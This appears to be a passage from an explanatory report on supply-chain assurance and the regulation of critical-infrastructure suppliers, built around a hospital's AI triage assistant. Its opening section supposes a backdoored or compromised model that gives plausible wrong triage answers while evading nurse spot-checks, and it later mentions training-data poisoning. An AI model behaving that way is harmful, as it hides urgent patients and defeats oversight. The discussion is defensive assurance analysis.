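The hospital can address most of these defeaters. It can ask the provider which cloud company it uses, repeat the drill at night, and run the packages where malware could reach little of value.

The claim about model behavior is still the weakest. The hospital can't examine the model's weights, and 500 cases without an error are limited evidence. A model that underrated 0.6% of urgent patients would still pass such a test about 5% of the time, and in a department with 20 urgent patients a day, it would miss one roughly every eight days. This calculation holds only for patients who resemble those in the test, so it doesn't cover a backdoor.

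The fallback doesn't fill this gap, because staff switch to paper only when they notice a problem. They would notice an outage at once, but a compromised model could keep giving plausible wrong answers. Suppose 12 patients arrive each hour, the model gets one in ten wrong, and nurses rate every fourth patient themselves as a check. In the first hour they would check three patients and have a 27% chance of finding an error (1 − 0.9³). They would then have to recognize the error as more than an ordinary mistake. The evidence therefore supports the top claim for outages but not for a silent compromise.

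*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes three ways to handle an unanswered defeater: refute it, reduce it, or openly accept it as a residual doubt. The paper's example is a claim that monitoring detects all new cyberattacks within a day. It assumes the remaining doubt is minor because the doubt is about how quickly monitoring detects attacks, not whether it detects them. The hospital can't assume this because its claim has a one-hour limit.

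A better solution is to change how the department uses the assistant. A nurse could rate every patient before seeing the assistant's suggestion, and the assistant could only raise that rating. A compromised model could then waste doctors' time but couldn't hide an urgent patient from the nurse. This would use up some of the time the assistant was supposed to save. If the hospital won't accept that, it should limit the top claim to outages.

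### Evidence that rests on one supplier's word

When an argument needs all of its claims, its conclusion can't be more certain than the weakest claim. Suppose the hospital is 70% sure of the claim about model behavior and 95% sure of each of the other four. It can be at most 70% sure that all five are true. That figure falls to 57% if the claims are independent, and to 50% if no two of them can be false together.

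Several items of evidence for the same claim should increase confidence only if they can be wrong for different reasons. Suppose the model's provider sends the hospital a completed questionnaire, a certificate and a summary of its own tests, all to show that nobody can change the model without approval. If each had an independent 10% chance of being misleading, the chance that all three were misleading would be 0.1%. But the certificate's auditor may also have relied on the provider's account. If there is a 5% chance that the account is wrong and all three documents repeat it, the chance that all three are misleading rises to about 5.1%. Most of that risk comes from the shared source, as it does when two suppliers use the same cloud region.

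The hospital should therefore record who first observed each fact, and count all evidence that relies on one supplier's claims as a single item. A small test run by the hospital itself may add more evidence than another document from the provider.

These percentages are invented, and a hospital would struggle to justify real ones. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* describes calculating confidence as a research topic and expects many teams to make a qualitative judgment instead. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) rejects the idea that one number can express confidence in a case. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that people can manipulate such numbers to make a case look rigorous. It recommends that teams record why they dismissed each defeater and what they assumed, which lets a reviewer check the reasoning.

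### When a new version reopens the case

Each piece of evidence applies to the version that someone examined, so the hospital should link it to a package's hash or a model's exact name. When a package changes, automated tools can update the inventory, check the provenance and enforce the cooldown. When the model or its instructions change, the hospital has to repeat the 500-case test. The drill's results stay valid until the staffing or the paper procedure changes. An urgent security fix may not leave time for every check, so the hospital should decide beforehand which checks can wait and treat the affected claims as open until those checks are done.

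Incidents elsewhere can also require changes to an assurance case. After the TanStack attack, any hospital that had treated valid provenance as proof of a clean build needed to revise its argument, even if it used no TanStack packages. The revision is easier if the case states that assumption explicitly.

*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) proposes a way to make reassessment repeatable. An assessor scores each security control from 0 to 3 using files such as lockfiles and build logs, and fixed rules convert the scores into a rating of how feasible each known attack technique is. In a test on five open-source AI projects, raising a selected group of controls to the top score improved the overall results but left the worst-case risk unchanged, because that risk depended on controls outside the group. Similarly, better provenance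 checks would strengthen the hospital's claim about origin but wouldn't help with a backdoor in the model.

### What each kind of supplier evidence shows

Much of the evidence in an assurance case comes from suppliers, some of whom are legally required to provide it. The customer can draw different conclusions from each kind of evidence.

| Evidence | What the customer can conclude | What remains uncertain |
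|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | The supplier is willing to make the statement | Whether it is true |
| Questionnaire | The supplier says it has certain controls | Whether they work and cover every system |
| Certificate or audit report | An outsider found that certain controls met set requirements | Anything outside the audit's scope or after its date |
| Independent testing | Testers found certain faults, or none, in one version | Faults they didn't look for, and later versions |
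| Continuous monitoring | The systems visible to the monitor show no known problem at present | Systems it can't see, often including the build pipeline |

Customers often accept one kind of evidence in place of another. *No Silver Bullet* (2025), an interview study of Danish software suppliers, reports that a questionnaire may replace an audit report if the supplier has no report. Suppliers spend a lot of time answering similar but not identical questionnaires. Audits are expensive, and one participant said the company couldn't use its audit in marketing because it had paid the auditor.

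A dispute in March 2026 showed how hard it can be to judge a certificate from outside. An anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a company that automates compliance work, of fabricating evidence for security certifications and sending customers to auditors who approved reports without proper checks. According to TechInformed, Delve denied the accusation, said that independent auditors issue all final reports, and offered free re-audits. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) points out that companies that relied on flawed certifications might also be liable. LiteLLM, a Delve customer, was advertising compliance with SOC 2, a common standard for such audits, when attackers published malicious versions of its package. Even a flawless audit might not have prevented this, because the publishing token leaked through another company's scanner.

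### Do questionnaires and ratings predict breaches?

Woods and Seymour's *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (2024) reviewed 18 studies that compared organizations' security measures with what later happened to them. Most of the studies came from insurers and security companies, and Woods and Seymour both have ties to Coalition, a cyber insurer.

Questionnaire answers contain some information. The insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared clients' answers with their claims in *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*. Organizations that reported hardening their systems, for example by switching off features they didn't need, were 5.58 times less likely to make a claim. Those that reported using multi-factor authentication were only 1.44 times less likely to do so, the smallest effect among the 11 controls tested, even though Microsoft had found that multi-factor authentication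 reduced the risk to an individual account by about 99%. One explanation is that an organization can truthfully answer "yes" while leaving some accounts unprotected. Woods and Seymour called self-reported answers unreliable in slides for US insurance regulators, included in NAIC's *Cybersecurity (H) Working Group* (2024).

Security ratings rely mainly on scans from outside, which don't depend on the supplier's honesty but miss most internal systems. Insurers' studies found that slow patching, which scans can often detect, was among the best predictors of claims. *Risky Business* (2019) found that the link between visible weaknesses and infections varied with the type of organization. Size can also matter more than security. In a study of web-hosting companies that Woods and Seymour reviewed, the number of addresses and domains a company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse, and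 adding dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%.

The most relevant study for a hospital, *The relationship between cybersecurity ratings and the risk of hospital data breaches* (Choi and Johnson, 2021), compared 257 US hospitals that had suffered a breach with 331 similar ones that hadn't. It used ratings from the company BitSight, on a scale from 250 to 900. Each extra point was associated with 0.6% lower odds of a breach, so 50 points would mean about 26% lower odds. At a rating of 300, the estimated chance of a breach in a year was 49%, with a plausible range of 22% to 77%. At ratings of 450 and above, the range included zero, and most hospitals scored above 600. The percentages are also too high for hospitals in general, because the study deliberately included so many that had suffered a breach.

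A very low rating is therefore a good reason to question a supplier, but a high one is weak reassurance. These studies show correlations, and well-run organizations may differ from others in many ways. The studies also measured harm to the rated organization itself, whereas the hospital needs to know whether a supplier will pass malware or a faulty update on to its customers.

### The Nimrod safety case

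On September 2, 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the aircraft without automatic fire suppression. The aircraft had recently been declared safe in a safety case, which is an assurance case whose top claim is that a system is safe. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, became the best-known criticism of safety cases.

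The review's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, blames a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Preparing the safety case became a form-filling exercise. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) adds that the ministry outsourced the work to the manufacturers and that the people who flew and maintained the aircraft had no part in it. About 40% of the risks remained open or poorly controlled, including the one that caused the fire. An earlier inquiry into a British rail crash had similarly found that auditors followed paper trails without asking whether the safety case was adequate.

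A hospital could easily repeat these mistakes. It might buy a long case from a consultant, file it, and cite two years of trouble-free triage whenever someone asked about the model. Elaborate diagrams would make this worse. Haddon-Cave saw GSN charts that were yards long and warned that their complexity gives false comfort.

But Haddon-Cave considered safety cases invaluable and wanted to reform them. The review proposed calling them "risk cases", so that the people writing them would look for dangers instead of assuming safety. It also recommended that they be short and that the organization write them itself, with a major role for frontline staff. In the triage case, a night nurse would probably have seen what was wrong with a daytime drill.

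People who write a case about their own system may still share blind spots, so someone else needs to challenge it. Haddon-Cave cites the safety researcher Tim Kelly, who observed that teams often lack anyone with the skills to challenge a case. The challenger shouldn't be the person who chose the supplier, and should be able to demand new evidence, such as an unannounced drill.

*Assurance 2.0* (2020) makes this challenge part of the method. It calls for arguments whose conclusion must be true if the smaller claims are true, which makes gaps easier to see. The team must also search systematically for defeaters and record its answers to them. It can write a counter-case, which argues for the opposite conclusion. A counter-case for the Nimrod might have started with its history of fuel leaks and the hot pipes nearby. One against the hospital's top claim would probably start with the possibility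 that a model is wrong without anyone noticing.

This search can become a formality too. *Defeater Cards* describes "confidence-inflating" defeaters, which make a case look well tested without seriously challenging it. A team might list a dozen objections it can easily answer and leave out the one it can't. The challenger should therefore choose the objections, and the hospital should be suspicious if none of them leads to a change in the system or the claim.

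## Rules for suppliers to critical infrastructure

A hospital that wants to challenge its own assurance case needs evidence that only its suppliers have. One hospital has little power to make a large cloud company or model provider provide it, but a government can require it by law. Some rules apply to products, some to how companies develop software, some to the operators of essential services, and some to the few suppliers that a whole sector shares. Governments are also taking new powers to exclude suppliers they distrust.

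The table gives the position on December 5, 2026. Where a penalty has two figures, the higher one is the maximum.

| Rule | Who is bound | Evidence owed | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) | Makers of digital products sold in the EU | Reports of exploited flaws; later also a technical file with an SBOM | The maker itself for most products, outside assessors for some riskier types, then national authorities | €15 million or 2.5% of turnover | Reporting since September 2026, main duties from December 2027 |
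| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of the systems | Technical documentation and test results | The provider or an outside assessor, then national authorities | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| US secure-development attestations | Sellers of software to federal agencies | A signed form | The agency that buys the software | Loss of the sale; liability for false statements | Each agency decides since January 2026 |
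| UK Software Security Code of Practice | Nobody | A self-assessment | Nobody | None | Voluntary since May 2025 |
| EU NIS2 Directive | Mostly medium-sized and large operators in 18 sectors | Proof of security measures; incident reports | National authorities | €10 million or 2% of turnover | Applies through national laws |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Operators, IT service companies, data centers and critical suppliers | Proof of security measures; incident reports | 12 regulators | £17 million or 4% of turnover, as first introduced | Not yet law |
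| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Financial firms and 19 technology providers | Contract registers, test results, answers to supervisors | Financial supervisors | For providers, 1% of daily turnover for each day, for up to six months | Applies since January 2025 |
| UK critical third parties regime | Nine providers | Self-assessments, test results, incident reports | Three financial regulators | Public censure or limits on services | First designations in July 2026 |

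### Products

The CRA covers a wide range of goods, including baby monitors, smartwatches, apps and computer programs, according to the Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). The law excludes medical devices, which have their own rules, and online services that no product needs to work. A hosted model that the booking company reaches over the network would therefore usually fall outside it.

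The first duties began on September 11, 2026. *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lists the deadlines. A maker that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The first two deadlines also apply to a severe incident that affects a product's security, but the final report is then due a month after the 72-hour notification.

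The reports go to ENISA and to a national incident-response team, which passes them to the teams of other countries where the product is sold. The law only requires makers to send the reports to these authorities and to inform affected users separately, although *CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026) describes the reports as public. An incident inside a company's development systems must be reported only if it compromises products or could do so (Brombach, 2026), which the break-in at SolarWinds' build servers clearly did.

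There are no published results from the first three months. The reporting platform was not yet available on September 3, eight days before the deadline, but it was running by September 14 (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*). Security experts warned in a 2023 open letter that a store of information about unrepaired flaws would attract spies. The final law lets authorities delay passing on a report in exceptional circumstances, which reduces the number of places it could be stolen from but doesn't remove the danger.

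From December 2027, makers will also have to sell products without known exploitable flaws, provide security updates (usually for at least five years), and check the components they take from others. They will need an SBOM, but it only has to list top-level dependencies.

The SBOM duty would have helped little against Log4Shell, because Log4j was usually an indirect dependency. Authorities would have learned from early warnings which products attackers were exploiting, but the flaw itself was already public. The duty to keep repairing products would probably have helped most, although the CRA binds only the makers. Vulnerable copies remained in use for years, partly because some makers never supplied a fix and partly because some customers never installed one.

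A 24-hour reporting deadline is also too slow to stop a worm. ChainDrop spread to hundreds of packages within hours. But a report the next day could still help victims replace stolen credentials before the thief used them.

### The burden on volunteers

Open-source developers feared that early drafts of the CRA would give people who share code for free the same duties as companies that sell it. The final law exempts people who don't make money from their software. It also creates a category with lighter duties, the open-source steward, for foundations and other organizations that support projects meant for commercial use. Authorities can't fine stewards, but stewards must have a security policy and cooperate with authorities. They must also report exploited flaws and severe incidents to the extent that they take part in development.

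A company that puts a free component into a paid product is responsible for that component. If the company finds a flaw, it must tell the maintainer, and if it writes a fix, it must share the code. This divides the work more fairly than during the Log4j emergency, when companies waited for volunteers to repair the flaw.

The burden may still reach volunteers indirectly. Thousands of companies will have to show that they checked their components, and the cheapest way to do that is to send the maintainer a questionnaire or scanner output. Maintainers can ignore these requests, but answering them or explaining why a warning is false takes time. XZ's only maintainer was already overworked when the attacker offered to help. The law doesn't require companies to pay for the components they use, so maintainers may get more requests without more people to help answer them.

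XZ is also a hard case for the law. Its maintainer would have had no legal duties. A company selling a Linux distribution would have had to examine XZ, but a reasonable check in 2024 would have shown an active project with no known flaws.

### AI systems

The EU's AI Act also requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts to alter their behavior. Where appropriate, their providers must take measures against poisoned training data and tampering with pretrained models. The Act lists emergency patient triage among the high-risk uses, so it would cover the triage assistant in the hospital's assurance case.

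The EU has postponed these duties, which were due to apply from August 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to listed uses such as triage, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, including many medical devices. Since August 2025, providers of the largest general-purpose models have had a separate duty to protect the models and their infrastructure against theft and tampering.

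The postponed duties would make the hospital's supplier record what it did about poisoning, but they can't guarantee that the measures worked. A provider could test a dataset like the one Clarke and colleagues built in isolation, honestly document the harmless result and still sell a compromised model. The records would be most useful after an incident, when investigators need to know which data went into which version.

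### Development practice

The US federal government tried to use its purchasing power to make software more secure. After the attack on SolarWinds, President Biden's 2021 executive order on cybersecurity told agencies to buy only from software makers that followed secure development practices. These requirements were based on the Secure Software Development Framework. NIST published the current version in 2022, with four groups of practices: preparing the organization, protecting the software, producing well-secured software and responding to vulnerabilities. A 2024 profile adapts the framework to AI, for example by adding protection for model weights and checks of training data for poisoning.

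In 2024, software makers began signing a standard form, usually in the name of the chief executive or a deputy. They declared, for example, that they kept their build environments separate and protected and tried to track where their components came from. Agencies didn't normally receive supporting evidence. In January 2025, Biden ordered a stricter system in which makers would submit evidence and CISA would check it.

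President Trump removed that system in June 2025, before it started. In January 2026, the White House budget office withdrew the rule that had made the form compulsory. The office considered the process unproven and burdensome, and argued that it put compliance ahead of security. Each agency now sets its own requirements according to risk, and may still ask for the form or an SBOM.

The form might not have stopped the SolarWinds attack that inspired it. SolarWinds would have had to declare that its build environment was secure, but the company didn't know about the intruders, so its executives could have signed in good faith. If the form had made them examine the build servers first, it might have exposed weaknesses, but it didn't require an outside examination. The stricter system would have had a better chance of stopping the attack, especially if the evidence had included builds that someone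 else could repeat. SolarWinds later began comparing separate builds, which would have been more useful to its customers than any signed declaration.

No published study compares the security of companies that signed the form with that of companies that didn't, so the budget office was right that the form was unproven. But its decision ended the chance to find out whether checked evidence would work better. Suppliers may now face different demands from each agency, which could mean more paperwork for those that sell to many.

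Britain chose a voluntary approach. Its Software Security Code of Practice, published in May 2025, has 14 principles about secure design, protection of the build environment, maintenance and communication with customers. Suppliers can assess themselves against these principles. A hospital can use the code as a list of questions to put into a contract, though a supplier that refuses to answer them risks only losing the sale.

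### Operators of essential services

Rules for operators make organisations such as hospitals responsible for the risks their suppliers bring. The EU's NIS2 Directive requires operators in sectors such as health, energy and transport to manage the security of their relationships with direct suppliers. They must consider each supplier's weaknesses and the quality of its development practices. They must also plan how to keep working during a disruption. Authorities can inspect the most important operators at any time, but usually act against others only after signs of a problem. EU countries had until October 2024 to write NIS2 into national law. In May 2025 the European Commission formally warned 19 of them that they had not fully done so.

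The duty covers only direct suppliers, although those suppliers may have important suppliers of their own. A hospital could meet the duty by examining the booking company thoroughly, without ever learning which cloud region the company's log-in service uses.

The attack on Change Healthcare happened in the United States, where NIS2 doesn't apply, but it is a good test of this approach. A similar law would have required hospitals to plan for losing their claims processor, and regulators could have asked to see the plans. That might have helped a great deal, since many hospitals struggled to switch processors during the outage. But besides a written plan, the hospitals needed working connections to a second processor, and a regulator would have had to insist on a test.

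Britain still uses regulations from 2018 that cover energy, transport, health, drinking water and some digital services. According to the UK government's *Summary of the Bill*, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend them to data centers, companies that manage other organizations' IT, and companies that control large amounts of electrical demand, for example by scheduling electric car charging. UKAuthority's *Government sets out main points of cyber security bill* puts the number of IT management companies at 900 to 1,100. The 2025 plan it describes would also make operators manage supply-chain risks through measures such as contract terms.

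Regulators could also designate critical suppliers. According to the UK government's *Designating critical suppliers*, a company would qualify only if all of the following were true:

- It supplies a regulated organization directly.
- It relies on computer systems to do so.
- An incident affecting those systems could disrupt an essential or digital service.
- That disruption would probably have a significant effect on the economy or daily life.

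The regulator would also have to consider whether customers could buy the service elsewhere and whether another law already dealt with the risk. The supplier could appeal to a tribunal.

The government's main example is Synnovis, a company that runs pathology laboratories for London hospitals. A cyberattack in June 2024 disrupted more than 11,000 appointments and operations, and contributed to the death of a patient. Synnovis would probably have met all four conditions for designation. Designation might have led to better defenses, but it's impossible to say how much better, because the government has left the duties of designated suppliers to later regulations. Early notification would have done little to help the hospitals, because they noticed at once that test results had stopped. They needed another laboratory with spare capacity, and the government hasn't said in its published plans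 that a regulator could require that.

Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting)* (2026) records a proposal by some members of Parliament to reduce concentration by limiting how many customers in a sector one IT management company may serve. The limit would reduce the reach of a single break-in, but it would also force some operators to leave a good supplier for a worse one. It would not address the risk from several small suppliers that all rely on the same cloud. The government's June summary of the Bill includes no such limit.

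The Bill would require a first incident notification within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours, even for break-ins that have not yet disrupted anything. Data centers and providers of digital and IT management services would also have to notify customers likely to be affected. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) notes that this duty begins only after the full report, so customers might wait more than three days. It adds that a genuine warning may resemble a fraudulent one, since both tell people to change their passwords. Suppliers should therefore agree with customers in advance how they will send warnings and how customers can verify them.

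On November 24, the House of Commons considered the House of Lords' changes to the Bill, and the Lords will return to it on December 7. Most of the new duties will need further regulations even after the Bill becomes law. Martin (2026), in *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*, reports that a Lords committee called the Bill's scope limited, and that observers had criticized the government for leaving out most of the public sector. An amendment the government proposed in October is meant to help it learn how AI-related security incidents happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, but this too depends on later regulations.

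### Direct oversight of shared suppliers

A bank may have a legal duty to manage the risk of relying on Amazon Web Services but be unable to make the company change anything. In finance, the EU and Britain therefore oversee some technology companies directly.

Under DORA, financial firms keep registers of their technology contracts, which EU supervisors use to identify the providers the sector depends on most. In November 2025 they designated 19 providers as critical. National Technology's *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered 'critical' tech providers to financial sector* names eight of them, the European arms of Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services, IBM, Orange, Bloomberg, Tata Consultancy Services and London Stock Exchange Group. The other 11 are Accenture, Capgemini, Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Equinix, FIS, InterXion, Kyndryl, NTT Data, Oracle and SAP.

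Supervisors can demand information from these providers, inspect their premises and make recommendations. A provider may refuse a recommendation if it explains why. As a last resort, national authorities can tell financial firms to stop using the service, but they would hesitate to do this with a cloud company that hundreds of banks rely on. The daily penalty in the table applies to providers that fail to cooperate with an investigation. DORA also requires the most important financial firms to let testers imitate real attackers at least once every three years, and any technology suppliers the test covers must take part.

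Britain's rules have been in force since January 2025, but the Treasury designated no suppliers until July 2026, when it named Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reports that it added five more in November: BlackRock, which runs the investment platform Aladdin; the data company Bloomberg; and Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, which provide payment and other financial technology. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Bloomberg are on both the British and the European lists. British and European regulators agreed in January 2026 to coordinate their oversight, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026).

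British regulators can require scenario tests, in which a provider shows how it would cope with a severe disruption. Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* also lists staged incident reports, self-assessments and reviews by outside experts. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* says that designation isn't the same as authorization, and that the regulators look only at the resilience of services to British finance. Banks remain responsible for choosing and managing their suppliers. A bank that treats designation as approval makes the same mistake as a user who treats a valid signature as proof that software is safe.

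The AWS outage of October 2025 preceded both lists. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* cites it to show why Britain wanted the regime. A test would probably not have revealed the rare timing error that started the outage, but it could have exposed the missing recovery procedure that prolonged it. A test that assumed the loss of the whole Virginia region might also have shown that some log-ins elsewhere depended on it. But a regime limited to services for British finance might not examine recovery tools in Virginia closely enough, so the benefit depends on how broadly regulators define the test.

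Neither list includes CrowdStrike, despite the outage it caused in 2024, or any company whose main business is making AI models. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee called for the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. Four large cloud companies that also host AI models are now designated, but this doesn't give regulators the same view of an independent model maker.

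### Why other sectors have less oversight

The booking company's cloud provider may have to run a test for banks but has no similar duty to hospitals. One reason is that financial regulators have better information about suppliers. DORA's registers show them which contracts each firm holds, and Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* reports that British firms will have to tell regulators more about their suppliers from 2027. Most health and transport regulators lack such a record, so they can't reliably tell which suppliers are critical.

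Financial supervision is also older and better resourced. US regulators have had the legal power to examine companies that provide services to banks since 1962. A failed payment at one bank quickly affects other banks, so supervisors are used to looking beyond individual firms. A hospital's failure does more harm to patients but doesn't normally stop a hospital in another city from operating.

Responsibility in other sectors is more divided. Britain's 12 regulators cover different services, and in health, water and road transport they also differ between England, Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland. The government says they have applied the current rules inconsistently and can't recover all their costs. Separate regulators make sense because a gas pipe and a patient database need different safeguards, but a cloud company that serves both may have no regulator with a full view of it.

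The Bill's power to designate critical suppliers is modeled partly on the financial regime and would fill some of this gap. In the government's example, a company serves both water and energy operators from the same computer systems. Each regulator would designate the company separately, and the two would share information and agree on timing. This coordination should avoid some duplication, but a single lead regulator would be simpler for a supplier that serves six sectors.

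### Excluding suppliers

All the rules above assume that a supplier wants to be secure. Governments worry that a hostile state could order a company under its control to spy or to disable the equipment it supplies. Tests can't rule this out, because the supplier could add the harmful change in a later update.

In August 2026, the British government proposed to let ministers intervene when an essential service uses a risky supplier. IT Pro's *UK gov floats new essential services measures* (2026) describes measures ranging from additional safeguards to gradual withdrawal or a ban on buying from the supplier. Operators could also volunteer for a risk assessment before they buy. The Record's *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* adds that ministers could make companies remove equipment they had already installed. The government would normally have to name the company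 that received an order, but it wouldn't have to name the supplier or send the supplier a copy of the order.

Secrecy may protect intelligence sources, but it also means that a hospital not under an order could buy the same product without knowing about the danger. A supplier that doesn't know of an order can't correct a mistake in it. The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic shows that governments can use such powers against a domestic company too, though in that case the courts could examine the reasons. Under the British proposal, Parliament would receive only yearly totals and the sectors involved.

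The two houses of Parliament also disagree about a register of foreign powers that pose a cyber threat. The Lords voted for one in October. In June, the Commons had rejected a similar register and voted 255 to 77 against requiring a strategy for reducing reliance on foreign technology, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*.

In January 2026, the European Commission proposed a revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act that would let it identify countries of concern and restrict their suppliers in the most sensitive parts of 18 critical sectors. Mobile networks would have to remove such suppliers' equipment from key areas within three years. At present, the EU gives advice on suppliers such as China's Huawei, and each country decides whether to restrict them. The European Parliament and the member states must still approve the proposal.

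Excluding suppliers by country would not have prevented any of the large incidents discussed earlier. NotPetya spread through a Ukrainian company's program, and SolarWinds and CrowdStrike are American companies. IT Pro mentions an attack in August in which hackers linked to Iran shut down a small British power plant for four days. They reached industrial controllers exposed to the internet, so removing that exposure would have helped regardless of who made the controllers. The case for exclusion is mainly about sabotage during a future conflict, so these incidents don't refute it, but they do show that exclusion can't replace ordinary security.

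Excluding a supplier can also make concentration worse. If an operator has three possible suppliers and the government bans one, a flaw in either of the others will affect more customers. Replacing equipment is also expensive. The British telephone company BT estimated in 2020 that limits on Huawei equipment would cost it about £500 million over five years. A phased withdrawal is usually more sensible than a sudden ban because it gives operators time to test the replacements.

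### Who pays when a supplier fails

Fines go to the state, so they don't compensate a hospital or its patients. Contracts could, but large suppliers usually limit what they will pay. For products sold from December 9, 2026, a revised EU law on defective products treats software as a product. An injured person won't have to prove that the maker was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the harm. A missing security update can count as a defect. The law covers private individuals' injuries, damaged property and lost data, so a patient hurt by faulty software could claim, but a hospital that lost income could not. Free software developed outside a business is exempt.

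Supporters of liability argue that it puts the cost on the party best able to prevent the flaw. In a supply chain, it is hard to decide which party that is. If a credential stolen from a scanner leads to a malicious package, which then infects the booking company's product, a court would have to divide the blame among several companies and perhaps a volunteer. The EU law helps the victim by allowing a claim against the maker of the finished product, who can then try to recover money from others. A small maker may be unable to pay, and may never recover anything from a supplier whose contract excludes liability.

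Personal liability is more controversial. Under NIS2, an organization's leaders must approve its security measures and can be liable for breaching that duty. British peers debated liability for executives in September, as SC Media UK's *UK peers debate personal liability for executives in cybersecurity bill* reported. Liability could make boards take security seriously, but it could also make staff afraid to write down what they know. The US financial regulator sued SolarWinds and its security chief in 2023 over the company's statements about its security. A judge dismissed most of the case in 2024, and the regulator dropped the rest in November 2025. An assurance case needs an honest internal record of weaknesses, so a law that punishes leaders should treat a known and openly managed weakness more leniently than a hidden one.

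### What the rules cost and whether they work

The British government estimates that its Bill will cost less than £150 million a year. It also says that cyberattacks cost British businesses £14.7 billion a year. If both figures are right, the Bill would pay for itself by preventing about 1% of those losses:

£150 million / £14.7 billion ≈ 1.0%

This makes the Bill look worth its cost, but many of the losses fall on companies it doesn't cover, so it would have to prevent a larger share of the losses it can affect. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out harm to patients and rare catastrophes. The government also cites an estimate that an attack on the electricity network of London and southeast England could cost up to £442 billion over five years. That figure comes from a scenario and depends on its assumptions as much as the insurers' estimates do.

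Paperwork adds to suppliers' compliance costs. A cloud company that also sells software could have to report one attack separately under the CRA, NIS2 and DORA while its specialists are needed for repairs. ENISA's platform lets manufacturers report once for all countries under the CRA, but it doesn't by itself combine reporting under the different laws. A common form would save time without weakening any duty.

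There is little evidence of the rules' benefits. Britain's 2018 regulations have the longest record of those covered here, and the government reviewed them in 2020 and 2022. The first review found that they were raising security standards but that sectors applied them unevenly. The second called them vital but said they needed updating. Better standards should reduce harm, but neither finding shows how many outages the regulations prevented or shortened. The number of nationally significant incidents handled by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre more than doubled in the year before September 2025, to 204. That doesn't show that the regulations failed, since attacks might have done more damage without them, and many victims were probably outside their scope.

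There is no evidence yet that the newer rules have had an effect. Europe's designated technology providers have been under direct oversight for about a year, and Britain's first ones for less than five months. The reports companies must now submit could eventually provide better evidence, if regulators publish how long each disruption lasted, which supplier caused it and whether a tested fallback worked. Regulators could then compare sectors that adopted a duty early with similar ones that adopted it later. In October the Lords voted for regular reviews of whether the British law is working, but the government opposed the reviews.
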